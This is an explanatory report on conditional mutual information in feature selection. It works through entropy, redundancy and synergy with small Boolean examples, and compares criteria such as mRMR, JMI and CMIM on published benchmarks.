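# Conditional mutual information as a measure of feature relevance

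## Mutual information, and how knowing one feature changes the value of another

Conditional mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average, for someone who already knows the values of some other variables. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it to score how relevant a feature is to the output they want to predict. A feature is an input variable, such as a patient's age or the activity of one gene, and the output might be a diagnosis.

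Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give the usual reasons for wanting such scores: better predictions, predictors that use fewer resources, and a better understanding of the process that generated the data. One of their examples is diagnosing cancer from gene activity, where a dataset has 6,000 to 60,000 features and usually fewer than 100 patients. Nobody can assess that many features by hand, so a rule has to score each one.

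A feature's value depends on which other features are already known. A second thermometer on the same wall adds very little to the first, although either one would be useful alone. A feature can also be uninformative until another feature is known. Conditional mutual information quantifies this dependence by assigning a feature a separate value for each set of other features that an observer might already know.

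### Entropy and mutual information

Write Y for the output and p(y) for the probability that it takes the value y. The entropy of Y is

H(Y) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

The surprise of a value y is log₂(1/p(y)), which is large for rare values and zero for a value that is certain to occur. Entropy is the average surprise, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

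Now let an observer learn a feature X. The uncertainty that remains about the output is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is the entropy of Y computed separately for each value of X and then averaged over those values. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

In words, it is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the output from learning the feature. An equivalent form compares probabilities directly:

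I(Y;X) = Σ_{x,y} p(x,y) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

Here p(y|x) is the predictive distribution, the probability of each output value given the feature. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities gives the eventual output probability p(y) before seeing X and p(y|x) after. Mutual information is the average increase in the logarithm of that probability. One bit of mutual information means that seeing X doubles the probability, in the geometric mean.

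Mutual information is symmetric, so X has as much information about Y as Y has about X. It is never negative, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. It is zero only when the two variables are independent, which gives it an advantage over correlation. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) point out in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* that correlation detects linear or roughly monotonic relationships, while mutual information detects dependence of any shape.

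The word "expected" in the definition matters because a particular value of a feature can leave an observer less sure than before. The observer's uncertainty cannot increase when averaged over all the feature's values.

### Conditioning and the chain rule

Let S be the conditioning set, the features whose values the observer already has, and let X_i be a feature outside it. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, of X_i with the output is

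I(Y;X_i|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|S,X_i)

The CMI is the expected drop in uncertainty about the target when an observer who already knows S also learns X_i. When S is empty, it reduces to ordinary mutual information. Like mutual information, it is never negative. It is zero exactly when learning X_i does not change the predictive distribution of an observer who knows S.

Adding and subtracting H(Y) turns this definition into something more useful:

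I(Y;X_i|S) = [H(Y) − H(Y|S,X_i)] − [H(Y) − H(Y|S)] = I(Y;S and X_i) − I(Y;S)

So the CMI of a feature is the information about Y in the set with the feature minus the information in the set without it. Anyone who knew I(Y;S) for every set S could therefore compute every CMI by subtraction, without going back to the data.

Repeating the step gives the chain rule. Start with nothing, add X₁, then X₂, and continue up to X_m:

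I(Y;X₁,…,X_m) = I(Y;X₁) + I(Y;X₂|X₁) + … + I(Y;X_m|X₁,…,X_{m−1})

Each term on the right is the information in a set of features minus the information in the set one feature smaller, so everything cancels except the information in the full set. In the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory*, Tulsiani (2025) derives the same rule from the corresponding rule for entropy. The argument works for any order of the features, so the total is always the same, but each feature's share generally changes with the order.

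### An exact copy, and exclusive or

Suppose X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. An observer who has both knows no more than an observer who has X₁, so the two sets have equal information about the output and

I(Y;X₂|X₁) = I(Y;X₁ and X₂) − I(Y;X₁) = 0

This holds however informative X₂ is alone. If the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and both features copy it, each feature gives 1 bit of information about the output when the other is unknown, and 0 additional bits when the other is known.

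The value falls to zero only if the copy is exact. Guyon and Elisseeff show this with two measurements of the same class that have independent noise. Averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √2 and separates the classes better than either measurement does alone. Suppose the output is a fair bit and two instruments each report it correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. One report alone gives 0.531 bits of information about the output, and the second adds 0.211 bits once the first is known. The observer is nearly certain of the output when the reports agree, but considers both values equally likely when they disagree.

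The opposite extreme is exclusive or, written XOR. Let A and B be independent fair bits and let Y = A XOR B, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Two of the four equally likely combinations give Y = 1, so H(Y) = 1. If A = 0, the output equals B and is still a fair bit. If A = 1, the output is the opposite of B and is again a fair bit. Learning A therefore changes nothing, and I(Y;A) = 1 − 1 = 0. By symmetry I(Y;B) = 0. But the two bits together fix the output completely, so

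I(Y;A|B) = H(Y|B) − H(Y|A,B) = 1 − 0 = 1

A feature that provides no information alone provides the full bit, the maximum possible, once its partner is known. Tulsiani uses the same case to warn that conditioning on more variables can raise mutual information, even though it can never raise entropy on average.

The pattern also appears outside logic gates. Guyon and Elisseeff draw it as four clouds of points at the corners of a square, with one class on each diagonal. The classes overlap entirely along either axis but are easy to tell apart in the plane, though not with a straight line. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) uses the term "interaction-only" for pairs of features that are predictive almost entirely in combination. It starts from the premise that methods that select features one at a time miss these pairs.

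### Redundancy, synergy and the net of the two

Redundancy is information about the output that several features each carry. Synergy is information about the output that is available only when the features are known together. Liardi and colleagues illustrate both with a pair of letters. If both letters contain the same plain message, they are redundant. If one letter is in cipher and the other explains how to decipher it, the pair is synergistic, because neither letter is useful alone.

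A natural test for which of the two is present is to compare the value of A with and without B:

I(Y;A|B) − I(Y;A)

This difference is the interaction information, which goes back to McGill's *Multivariate information transmission* (1954). It is negative when knowing B lowers the value of A, meaning that redundancy dominates, and positive when knowing B raises it, meaning that synergy dominates. It is −1 for the two features that repeat a fair bit, −0.320 for the two noisy instruments, and +1 for XOR. Some authors define it with the opposite sign, so that redundancy is positive, but this report follows the convention in Jakulin and Bratko's *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions*.

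By the chain rule, the difference equals I(Y;A and B) − I(Y;A) − I(Y;B). This expression is unchanged when A and B swap places, so B raises or lowers the value of A by exactly as much as A raises or lowers the value of B. All three variables can trade places, so the interaction information also equals I(A;B|Y) − I(A;B). If the two features are independent, I(A;B) is zero and the interaction information cannot be negative, so a net loss of value requires features that share information with each other. Jakulin and Bratko also conclude that the net effect between independent features is either nothing or synergy.

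The word "net" is needed because a pair of features can be redundant and synergistic at once. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2011) gives an example that combines the two extremes. Each feature consists of a letter and a digit. The letter is always the same in both features, while the digits are independent fair bits. The output is the shared letter followed by the XOR of the digits, and its entropy is 2 bits. Either feature alone determines the output's letter but not its digit, so it provides 1 bit of information about the output. An observer who already has one feature knows the letter, but needs the other feature to determine the output's digit, so that second feature also provides 1 bit. The interaction information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0. One bit of redundancy cancels one bit of synergy, giving the same result as for two features that don't affect each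 other's value.

Negative interaction information can hide synergy in the same way. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, consider an output with three equally likely values, 0, 1 and 2. One feature shows whether the output is 2, and the other shows whether it is 1. Each feature provides 0.918 bits of information about the output on its own and 0.667 bits given the other, so the interaction information is −0.252 bits after rounding. In their decomposition, this is 0.333 bits of synergy minus 0.585 bits of redundancy. There is synergy because both features are needed to always tell whether the output is 0.

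With more than two features, the sign of McGill's quantity no longer shows whether the features complement or duplicate one another. The quantity extends to three features by taking a difference of differences, and Williams and Beer get +1 bit for two very different systems. In one, the output is the parity of three fair bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1), so one or two of the bits give no information about it without the rest. In the other, all three features are copies of the output.

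Mutual information alone does not determine redundancy and synergy separately. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2021) explains why for two features, A and B. The information that A alone provides about the target is the part unique to A plus the redundant part. The information that A provides given B is the part unique to A plus the synergistic part. Subtracting the first quantity from the second gives synergy minus redundancy, so the interaction information is a net figure. There are four unknown parts (two unique, one redundant, one synergistic) but only three independent equations, so separating them requires an additional definition.

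The choice of that definition affects even very small systems. If Y = A AND B, where A and B are independent fair bits, each input provides 0.311 bits of information about Y alone and 0.5 bits given the other, a net gain of 0.189 bits. Griffith and Koch reason that independent features cannot overlap, so they assign the gate no redundancy and 0.189 bits of synergy. Williams and Beer's measure takes, for each output value, the smaller of the amounts of information that the features have about it. Since the two inputs are interchangeable, this measure counts all 0.311 bits as redundant and gives 0.5 bits of synergy. Both splits are consistent with the net gain. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals for making the split, with no consensus. The mutual information of 0.311 bits and the CMI of 0.5 bits do not depend on which one is used.

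### Three bits and one output

A slightly larger function has enough structure to tell different relevance scores apart and is still small enough to work by hand. Let A, B and C be independent fair bits and let

Y = A AND (B OR C)

For example, a pump runs when its switch is on (A) and at least one of its two power lines is live (B or C). The eight combinations of A, B and C are equally likely.

| A | B | C | B OR C | Y |
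|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 in three rows of eight, so

H(Y) = (3/8) log₂(8/3) + (5/8) log₂(8/5) = 0.954

If A = 0 the pump is off and no uncertainty remains. If A = 1 the output equals B OR C, which is 1 three times in four and has an entropy of 0.811. The average is H(Y|A) = 0.406, and so I(Y;A) = 0.549. (Differences of 0.001 here and below come from rounding.)

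If B = 0, the output equals A AND C, which is 1 one time in four and has an entropy of 0.811. If B = 1, the output equals A, a fair bit with an entropy of 1, which is higher than the initial 0.954. Learning that a power line is live therefore makes the state of the pump slightly harder to guess. Uncertainty still falls on average, to 0.906, so I(Y;B) = 0.049. B and C are interchangeable in the function, so I(Y;C) is also 0.049.

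If the observer already knows B, the information A provides depends on B's value. When B = 1, the output equals A, so A provides one bit. When B = 0, the output is A AND C, so A provides 0.311 bits, as in the AND gate above. The average is I(Y;A|B) = 0.656 bits. If the observer knows both B and C, A determines the output unless B and C are both 0, which happens one time in four, so I(Y;A|B,C) = 0.75 bits.

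The value of B also rises. Given A, B has no value when the switch is off. When the switch is on, the output is B OR C and the value of B is 0.311, so averaging the two cases gives I(Y;B|A) = 0.156. Given C, B has no value when C is live and a value of 0.311 when C is dead, so I(Y;B|C) is also 0.156. Given both A and C, B matters only when the switch is on and C is dead. This happens one time in four, and B then determines the output, so I(Y;B|A,C) = 0.25.

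The full set of values, in bits, is as follows.

| Already known | Uncertainty left about Y | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.954 | 0.549 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| A | 0.406 | known | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| B | 0.906 | 0.656 | known | 0.156 |
| C | 0.906 | 0.656 | 0.156 | known |
| A and B | 0.250 | known | known | 0.250 |
| A and C | 0.250 | known | 0.250 | known |
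| B and C | 0.750 | 0.750 | known | known |

The chain rule holds whatever order the features in the table are added in. Adding A, then B, then C gives 0.549 + 0.156 + 0.25, and adding B, then C, then A gives 0.049 + 0.156 + 0.75. Up to rounding, both sums equal the output's entropy of 0.954 bits, but the switch, A, contributes 0.549 bits in the first order and 0.75 in the second.

Every pair of features has the same interaction information, +0.107. This is expected for the switch and a power line, since each is useless without the other. It is more surprising that the net effect is also synergy for the two power lines, since they are backups for each other and an engineer would call them redundant. The synergy arises because the lines fail independently, so knowing the state of C shows when B matters. A CMI also averages over the values of the conditioning set. The 0.156 bits for B given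 C are the mean of 0 bits when C is working and 0.311 bits when C has failed.

Because the three bits are independent, no value in the table falls as the observer learns more. This would no longer be true if we added a fourth feature D that duplicated A. A would then be worth 0 to anyone who knew D, whatever else they knew, and its values would range from 0 to 0.75.

### Which features to take as known

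On these numbers, the switch is eleven times as informative as a power line to an observer who knows no other features, and three times as informative to one who knows all the others. The features keep the same order in this example, but the order can change. It does when Y = A XOR B and we add a weak feature W that matches Y 60% of the time, with errors independent of A and B. Alone, W provides 0.029 bits of information about Y and A provides none. Given the other two features, A provides 0.971 bits and W provides none.

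In a dataset with n features, each feature has 2^(n−1) possible conditioning sets. The switch has four, and one feature among thirty has more than half a billion. A relevance score has to reduce the values for these sets to a single number, so if the value changes with S, we have to decide which S the score should use.

Researchers choose the conditioning set S in five main ways. The simplest is to leave S empty and score each feature by itself, usually with a deduction for its pairwise overlap with other features. The leave-one-out score puts every other feature into S. The subset-averaged score takes a weighted mean over all conditioning sets, using weights that Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. The subset-maximum score keeps the largest value a feature reaches with any S, while related methods keep the smallest or attempt to split the information into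 redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Greedy selection and other sequential methods use the features already chosen or observed as S, so each feature's score depends on the order in which features are considered.

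## Scoring each feature by itself, with pairwise corrections

With an empty conditioning set, each feature's score is I(Y;X_i). An analyst ranks the features by score and keeps as many from the top as the task needs. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012) call this rule mutual information maximisation in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*. Marginal ranking is a more descriptive name, since each score uses only one feature and the output.

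### The case for ranking features one at a time

Scoring each feature by itself takes only n scores for n features, and each score needs only the joint distribution of two variables. Conditioning on several features requires much more data. Mielniczuk (2022), in *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection*, gives the example of 1,000 observations and a conditioning set of ten fair, independent bits. The ten bits have 1,024 combinations, so each combination has about one observation. With a single bit, each value has about 500. Battiti (1994), in *Using Mutual Information for Selecting Features in Supervised Neural Net Learning*, reports that an efficient estimator of the time needed millions of samples to handle more than three or four features together.

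A feature's marginal score also does not depend on which other features are in the dataset. In the pump example, the switch A scores 0.549 bits with or without its exact copy D in the dataset, but its CMI given all the other features falls to 0 when D is included.

Genome-wide association studies, which search for genetic variants linked to a disease or trait, test each variant separately for two reasons, usually with a regression that adjusts for ancestry. First, a typical study covers a million variants or more, and testing every pair among a million would take about 500 billion tests. The usual significance threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁸, already allows for a million tests and would have to become far stricter. Second, different studies measure different variants, and researchers can pool the results for one variant more easily when those results don't depend on which other variants each study measured.

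Scoring each variant given all the rest would work badly here. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so many are near copies of each other, and a variant that causes a disease might add almost no information about it once its neighbours were known. A hit in the marginal screen identifies only a stretch of the genome, so geneticists then need a conditional analysis to narrow it down.

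These studies seldom compute mutual information, but their approach is close to doing so. According to a large-sample result in Mielniczuk's review, if a feature and the output are independent, 2N times their estimated mutual information follows a chi-squared distribution, where N is the number of observations and the logarithms are natural. For variants with three genotypes and a disease that is present or absent, the distribution has two degrees of freedom. Ranking such variants by the p-values from this distribution gives the same order as ranking them by estimated mutual information.

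Marginal ranking chooses features that duplicate each other. When the pump dataset includes D, A and D score highest but together provide 0.549 bits, while A and B together provide 0.704. Fleuret (2004), in *Fast Binary Feature Selection with Conditional Mutual Information*, describes the same problem in face detection, where the features record edges at particular places in an image. The edges on the eyebrows and mouth are the most informative, and there are enough of them to fill the whole selection. Fleuret used 500 training images to choose 50 of 43,904 features and gave them to a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class. The classifier's error rate on test images was 24.77% with random features, 8.54% with marginal ranking, and 1.52% with a pairwise correction.

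### Four pairwise corrections

The best-known corrections choose features one at a time, starting with the one that has the highest marginal score. At each later step, every remaining candidate gets a new score that takes into account S, the set of k features already chosen.

The ideal score would be the candidate's CMI given S. Since interaction information is symmetric in its three variables, the CMI splits into

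I(Y;X_i|S) = I(Y;X_i) − I(X_i;S) + I(X_i;S|Y)

The first term is the candidate's marginal score, often called its relevance. The second is the information it shares with the chosen features, usually called the redundancy. The third is the information it shares with them among cases with the same output, which Brown and colleagues call the conditional redundancy. This third term has a plus sign, so a candidate correlated with the chosen features can still be valuable. For the two inputs of an XOR, the second term is 0 and the third is 1 bit.

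The last two terms involve all of S at once and are hard to estimate. Pairwise criteria replace them with quantities that involve the candidate and one chosen feature X_j at a time.

Battiti's criterion, mutual information feature selection or MIFS, keeps the first two terms:

MIFS(X_i) = I(Y;X_i) − β Σ_j I(X_i;X_j)

The sum runs over the chosen features, and the analyst sets β. Battiti found values between 0.5 and 1 suitable for many tasks, but called the sum a heuristic that users had to test on each problem.

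Peng, Long and Ding (2005), in *Feature selection based on mutual information*, replaced the sum with an average. This is the mRMR criterion, short for minimal redundancy, maximal relevance:

mRMR(X_i) = I(Y;X_i) − (1/k) Σ_j I(X_i;X_j)

Joint mutual information, or JMI, pairs the candidate with each chosen feature and adds up the information that the pairs have about the output:

JMI(X_i) = Σ_j I(Y;X_i and X_j)

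By the chain rule, each term I(Y;X_i,X_j) in the sum equals I(Y;X_j) + I(Y;X_i|X_j). The first part is the same for every candidate X_i, so we can drop it and divide by k, the number of chosen features, without changing the ranking. The score is then the candidate's average CMI given one chosen feature, (1/k) Σ_j I(Y;X_i|X_j).

The idea comes from Yang and Moody (1999), in *Data Visualization and Feature Selection*, though their experiment was simpler than the formula that now has the name. They used radar pulses of three classes, with 15 inputs per pulse. They chose the most informative input, then added the three inputs with the highest CMI given the first, without conditioning on the later choices. A neural network with these four inputs had clearly lower error rates than the average of 20 networks with four randomly chosen inputs each. They did not compare it with a network that used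 the four inputs with the highest marginal scores, so the experiment does not show how much conditioning helped.

Fleuret's criterion, conditional mutual information maximisation or CMIM, takes the minimum where JMI takes the average:

CMIM(X_i) = min_j I(Y;X_i|X_j)

A candidate scores well only if it adds information beyond each chosen feature taken separately. Its score is the minimum over the chosen features, which can't rise as S grows, so a program can skip any candidate whose last known score is already below the best in the current round. Fleuret used this to cut the face-detection selection time from 18.8 seconds to 0.255 seconds, with identical results.

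### The pump with a duplicate switch

The pump dataset with the extra feature D shows how the four criteria differ. All four choose A (or, equivalently, D) first, and B and C then tie for second. Suppose we select B. The table gives the candidates' scores, in bits, in the second and third rounds, with β = 1 for MIFS.

| Score | B after A | D after A | C after A and B | D after A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
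| True CMI | 0.156 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.049 | 0.549 | 0.049 | 0.549 |
| MIFS | 0.049 | −0.451 | 0.049 | −0.451 |
| mRMR | 0.049 | −0.451 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| JMI | 0.156 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.328 |
| CMIM | 0.156 | 0 | 0.156 | 0 |

In the second round, mRMR scores the copy at 0.549 − 1 = −0.451 and correctly rejects it. It scores B at only 0.049, a third of its true value, because it has no term to account for a power line being more informative once the state of the switch is known. JMI and CMIM are exact in this round because S contains only one feature.

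The criteria that average do worse in the third round. D still shares 1 bit with A but shares nothing with B, so mRMR halves the penalty and D scores 0.549 − 0.5 = 0.049. This ties it exactly with C, although C would add 0.25 bits and D would add nothing. JMI wrongly ranks D well ahead of C, because D adds 0 bits to A and 0.656 bits to B, for an average of 0.328. CMIM takes the minimum, 0, and so rejects D, the copy of A.

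The CMIM column assumes the published formula. In a 2007 erratum, Fleuret noted that the program also caps each score at the feature's marginal value, I(Y;X_i). With this cap, B would score 0.049 after A, and the second input of an XOR would score 0 even after the first was chosen. The error rates in the 2004 paper presumably come from the capped version.

### Deriving the criteria from a likelihood

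By 2011 researchers had published at least 17 criteria of this general kind, most of them built by hand from information terms. Brown and colleagues instead started from an objective, the conditional likelihood, and asked which assumptions would lead to each criterion.

Suppose a classifier sees only the features in S and gives each output value the probability q(y|x_S). Its log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to the outputs that occurred. As the number of observations grows, the negative of this average approaches a sum of three terms:

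E[log p(y|x_S)/q(y|x_S)] + I(Y;rest|S) + H(Y|all features)

The first term measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true predictive distribution for S. The second is the information about the output that the features outside S would still add, and it depends only on the choice of S. The third is the uncertainty that remains when every feature is known, which no choice can reduce. Brown and colleagues assume that an analyst can choose the features first and fit the classifier afterwards, which they call the filter assumption. The task is then to minimise the second term. By the chain rule, adding the feature with the highest CMI given S reduces that term the most in one step.

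This makes I(Y;X_i|S) the score that the pairwise criteria approximate, and Brown and colleagues fit most of them into one formula:

I(Y;X_i) − β Σ_j I(X_i;X_j) + γ Σ_j I(X_i;X_j|Y)

Every criterion of this form assumes that the chosen features are independent of one another given the candidate, and also given the candidate and the output together. If this is the only assumption, β and γ both equal 1. Lin and Tang proposed that version in 2006 as conditional infomax feature extraction (CIFE). A second assumption, that any two features are independent among cases with the same output, removes the last sum. A third, that any two features are independent overall, removes the middle sum.

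| Criterion | β | γ | Assumptions beyond the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFE | 1 | 1 | none |
| MIFS | set by the analyst, often 1 | 0 | the second; the third in part if β is below 1 |
| mRMR | 1/k | 0 | the second; the third more strongly as k grows |
| JMI | 1/k | 1/k | the second and third, both more strongly as k grows |
| Marginal ranking | 0 | 0 | the second and third in full |

CMIM also uses only pairwise quantities and needs the first assumption, but it takes a minimum, which does not fit the formula. Brown and colleagues found its probabilistic meaning harder to state.

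The derivation settles a disagreement about mRMR. Peng and colleagues presented mRMR as equivalent to choosing the features with the greatest joint dependence on the output. Brown and colleagues reject this because mRMR omits the conditional redundancy. The pump example is a small counterexample to the equivalence, since mRMR scores C and D equally even though their true CMI values differ.

The assumptions are demanding. For JMI to equal the CMI, Mielniczuk requires that each chosen feature, taken alone, make the candidate independent of all the other chosen features, both overall and given the output. Mielniczuk also relays an argument that the only plausible structure satisfying the first assumption, which CIFE needs, is one where the chosen features depend on the output only through the candidate. The candidate would then be at least as informative as all of them together, and a greedy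 search would have picked it first.

Mielniczuk also writes the CMI as a sum, which shows what the criteria leave out. The sum starts with the marginal score, then adds the candidate's interaction with the output and each chosen feature, then its interaction with the output and each pair of chosen features, and so on up to the whole of S. For C after A and B, the sum is 0.049 + 0.107 + 0.107 − 0.012, which is 0.25 after rounding. CIFE omits the last term and gives 0.262, which is close only because the interaction with the pair is small in this example.

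### Three-bit parity

A feature's relevance can come entirely from its interaction with a pair of features already selected. Let the output be the parity of three independent fair bits, X₁, X₂ and X₃, with X₁ and X₂ already in S. Given those two, X₃ determines the output, so its CMI is 1 bit, the most any feature could have.

Every pairwise quantity is zero. X₃ alone gives no information about the parity, and it is independent of X₁ and of X₂. It also remains independent of X₁ when the parity is known, because the unknown X₂ can make any values of X₁ and X₃ consistent with that parity. X₃ therefore scores 0 for any values of β and γ, and also under CMIM, since it adds no information to X₁ alone or to X₂ alone. An unrelated coin flip would get the same score, and a feature that matched the output 51% of the time, with independent errors, would outrank X₃ with a score of 0.0003 bits.

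More data would not help, because the true values of the pairwise terms are zero. Mielniczuk describes extensions of JMI and CIFE that include pairs of chosen features. These correctly score X₃ at one bit once X₁ and X₂ are in S, but they fail on four-bit parity. Getting X₁ and X₂ into S is also a problem, even with the exact CMI, when features are added one at a time, because each bit provides no information about the target until both of the others are known.

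### Accuracy, stability and small samples

Brown and colleagues compared nine criteria on 15 standard datasets with 13 to 256 features. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier with three neighbours because it makes few assumptions. They then used two larger datasets from a 2003 feature-selection challenge. Gisette is a handwriting task with 5,000 features and 6,000 training examples. Madelon is an artificial task with 500 features and 2,000 training examples, designed so that features have to be judged jointly. On these two datasets they could also run the exact criterion, which estimates the CMI given all the features chosen so far.

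| Criterion | Average accuracy rank, 15 datasets (1 is best) | Gisette test error | Madelon test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMI | 2.6 | 3.51% | 9.50% |
| mRMR | 3.6 | 2.94% | 35.83% |
| CMIM | 4.5 | 2.86% | 11.83% |
| Marginal ranking | 5.4 | 4.18% | 10.78% |
| CIFE | 5.9 | 6.85% | 9.50% |
| MIFS | 6.5 | 42.00% | 46.06% |
| Estimated CMI given S | not run | 8.06% | 21.39% |

MIFS fails because its penalty is a sum over the chosen features and keeps growing, while the marginal score stays within a fixed bound. After enough rounds, it picks whichever feature is least related to those already chosen, which is often noise. On Madelon, 92% of the features it chose were decoys that the organisers had planted. CIFE has a similar imbalance. mRMR and JMI prevent it by averaging, but averaging also lets the duplicate switch back in, which is a drawback when a dataset contains close copies.

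The conditional redundancy term helped on the Madelon dataset, where JMI and CIFE, which both include it, tied for the lowest error among the criteria. mRMR omits the term, and 82% of the features it chose were decoys. It did much worse there than marginal ranking, which makes no correction. On the 15 standard datasets, the term mattered much less than the balance between relevance and redundancy.

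The exact criterion did poorly on both challenge datasets, although it follows from the likelihood argument. On Gisette it selected 13 features and then could not distinguish between the rest, because every remaining candidate appeared to add nothing. Even 6,000 examples were too few to estimate the joint distributions involved, and two of the ten features Brown and colleagues kept were decoys. These results are the strongest practical argument for the pairwise criteria, which estimate the wrong quantity but do so well enough to be useful.

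To measure stability, Brown and colleagues drew 50 bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement) from each of the 15 datasets and checked how much the chosen sets of ten features agreed. Marginal ranking was the most stable, followed by JMI. MIFS and CIFE were among the least stable.

In a separate test on 11 of the datasets, the criteria had between 20 and 140 examples to work with. JMI, mRMR and CMIM beat the criteria with growing penalties, and marginal ranking moved between the two groups as the sample size changed. The pattern was less clear on five gene-expression and similar datasets with far more features than examples. On one of these, with 7,070 features and 72 patients, the best criterion made only three fewer errors than the worst.

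Brown and colleagues recommend JMI for its combination of accuracy and stability, and marginal ranking as a first step when data are extremely scarce. The evidence for JMI over its closest alternatives is modest. At the 99% confidence level, it was significantly more accurate than MIFS and one other criterion, but not significantly more accurate than mRMR, CMIM or marginal ranking.

### Recent comparisons and variants

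Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use these criteria as baselines, though not always in a way that tests the pairwise correction. *MINERVA* (2025) selects features with a neural estimate of mutual information. Its baselines include thresholded marginal scores and several methods based on random forests, but not mRMR, JMI or CMIM. *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark on real tabular data, includes both marginal ranking and mRMR. It discretizes features for mRMR but uses a nearest-neighbour estimator on continuous features for the marginal scores, so a difference between the two methods' results could come from the estimator rather than the redundancy penalty.

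*Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) uses JMI and CMIM for comparison, selecting three features with each. It describes CMIM as the more conservative because it penalises redundancy more heavily, a difference the duplicate switch illustrates.

Other work modifies parts of mRMR or applies it to newer problems. *KGroups* (2026), which proposes a method for high-dimensional biological data, lists variants that replace mutual information with other measures of dependence, including one that takes relevance from a random forest and redundancy from a nonlinear correlation coefficient. *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* replaces step-by-step selection with a single optimisation, using a penalty that sets some features' weights to zero. It then uses knockoffs, synthetic features that imitate the real ones,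 to control the share of false discoveries. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) uses ordinary mRMR to choose a small part of a benchmark from which a regression can predict the target score. None of these approaches adds a conditional redundancy term, so replacing the dependence measure alone would not let mRMR detect that the second input of an XOR is relevant.

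The choice of test data can determine the outcome of such comparisons. mRMR was within 0.1 percentage points of the best criterion on Gisette but more than 26 points behind on Madelon. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) examines the selection of datasets and baselines, including in the paper that introduced mRMR.

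## Scoring each feature given all the others

X_−i denotes all the features except X_i. The leave-one-out score, I(Y;X_i|X_−i), is the information about the output that an analyst loses by removing only X_i. Liu and Motani (2022) call this score the feature's unique relevance in *Improving Mutual Information based Feature Selection by Boosting Unique Relevance*. In the pump example, it is 0.75 bits for the switch and 0.25 bits for each power line.

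*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who has several biomarkers for a disease and wants to know whether one of them is necessary for the best possible prediction. The biomarker is unnecessary if its leave-one-out score is zero, which occurs exactly when the output is conditionally independent of the biomarker given the others. A high marginal score doesn't show that the biomarker is necessary, because the others may already provide the same information.

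Each input of an XOR scores 1 bit given the other, although marginal ranking misses both. The output has only 1 bit of entropy, so leave-one-out scores are not shares of a total. They count information that requires several features together once for each of those features, and omit information that several features duplicate.

### Strong relevance, weak relevance and the Markov blanket

Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, argued that relevance comes in two degrees. A feature is strongly relevant if p(y|x_i,x_−i) differs from p(y|x_−i) for some combination of values that can occur. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but such a difference appears when X_−i is replaced by some smaller subset of the other features. Otherwise it is irrelevant. A strongly relevant feature therefore has a positive leave-one-out score, a weakly relevant feature has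 a score of zero but a positive CMI given some smaller subset, and an irrelevant feature has a CMI of zero given any subset of the other features.

Kohavi and John's main example has five binary features. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, X₅ is always the opposite of X₃, and the output is X₁ XOR X₂. X₁ is strongly relevant and scores 1 bit. X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant, since a predictor needs one of them but not both. X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. The leave-one-out score is 0 for all four of these, so it does not distinguish the weakly relevant features from the irrelevant ones. Kohavi and John note that the same thing happens when analysts code a feature such as colour as one yes-or-no indicator per colour, which is common practice. Any one indicator follows from the rest, so every indicator scores 0 even if colour alone determines the output.

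A set of features that keeps all the information about the output has to include every strongly relevant feature. Without X_i, a set can contain at most I(Y;X_−i) bits about Y, which is less than the full amount if X_i has a positive score. Liu and Motani used this fact to modify selection criteria such as mRMR by adding an estimate of unique relevance to the score. They report 2% to 3% higher test accuracy with 25% to 30% fewer features on six public datasets with three classifiers.

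The argument applies to ideal predictors, though, and a restricted model can do better without a strongly relevant feature. Kohavi and John give an example in which the output is (X₁ AND X₂) OR X₃, the features are independent fair bits, and the model can only represent conjunctions. All three features are strongly relevant, but the best such model uses X₃ alone and is right 87.5% of the time, and adding X₁ or X₂ lowers its accuracy.

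A Markov blanket of the output is a smallest set of features that makes the output independent of all the remaining ones. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) states that this set is unique, and consists of the strongly relevant features, as long as no feature is a function of the others. That condition is slightly too weak. Suppose two features each consist of the same random letter and their own independent random digit, and the output is the letter. Neither feature determines the other, but either one determines the output, so each is a Markov blanket and neither is strongly relevant. The statement holds if every combination of feature values has positive probability.

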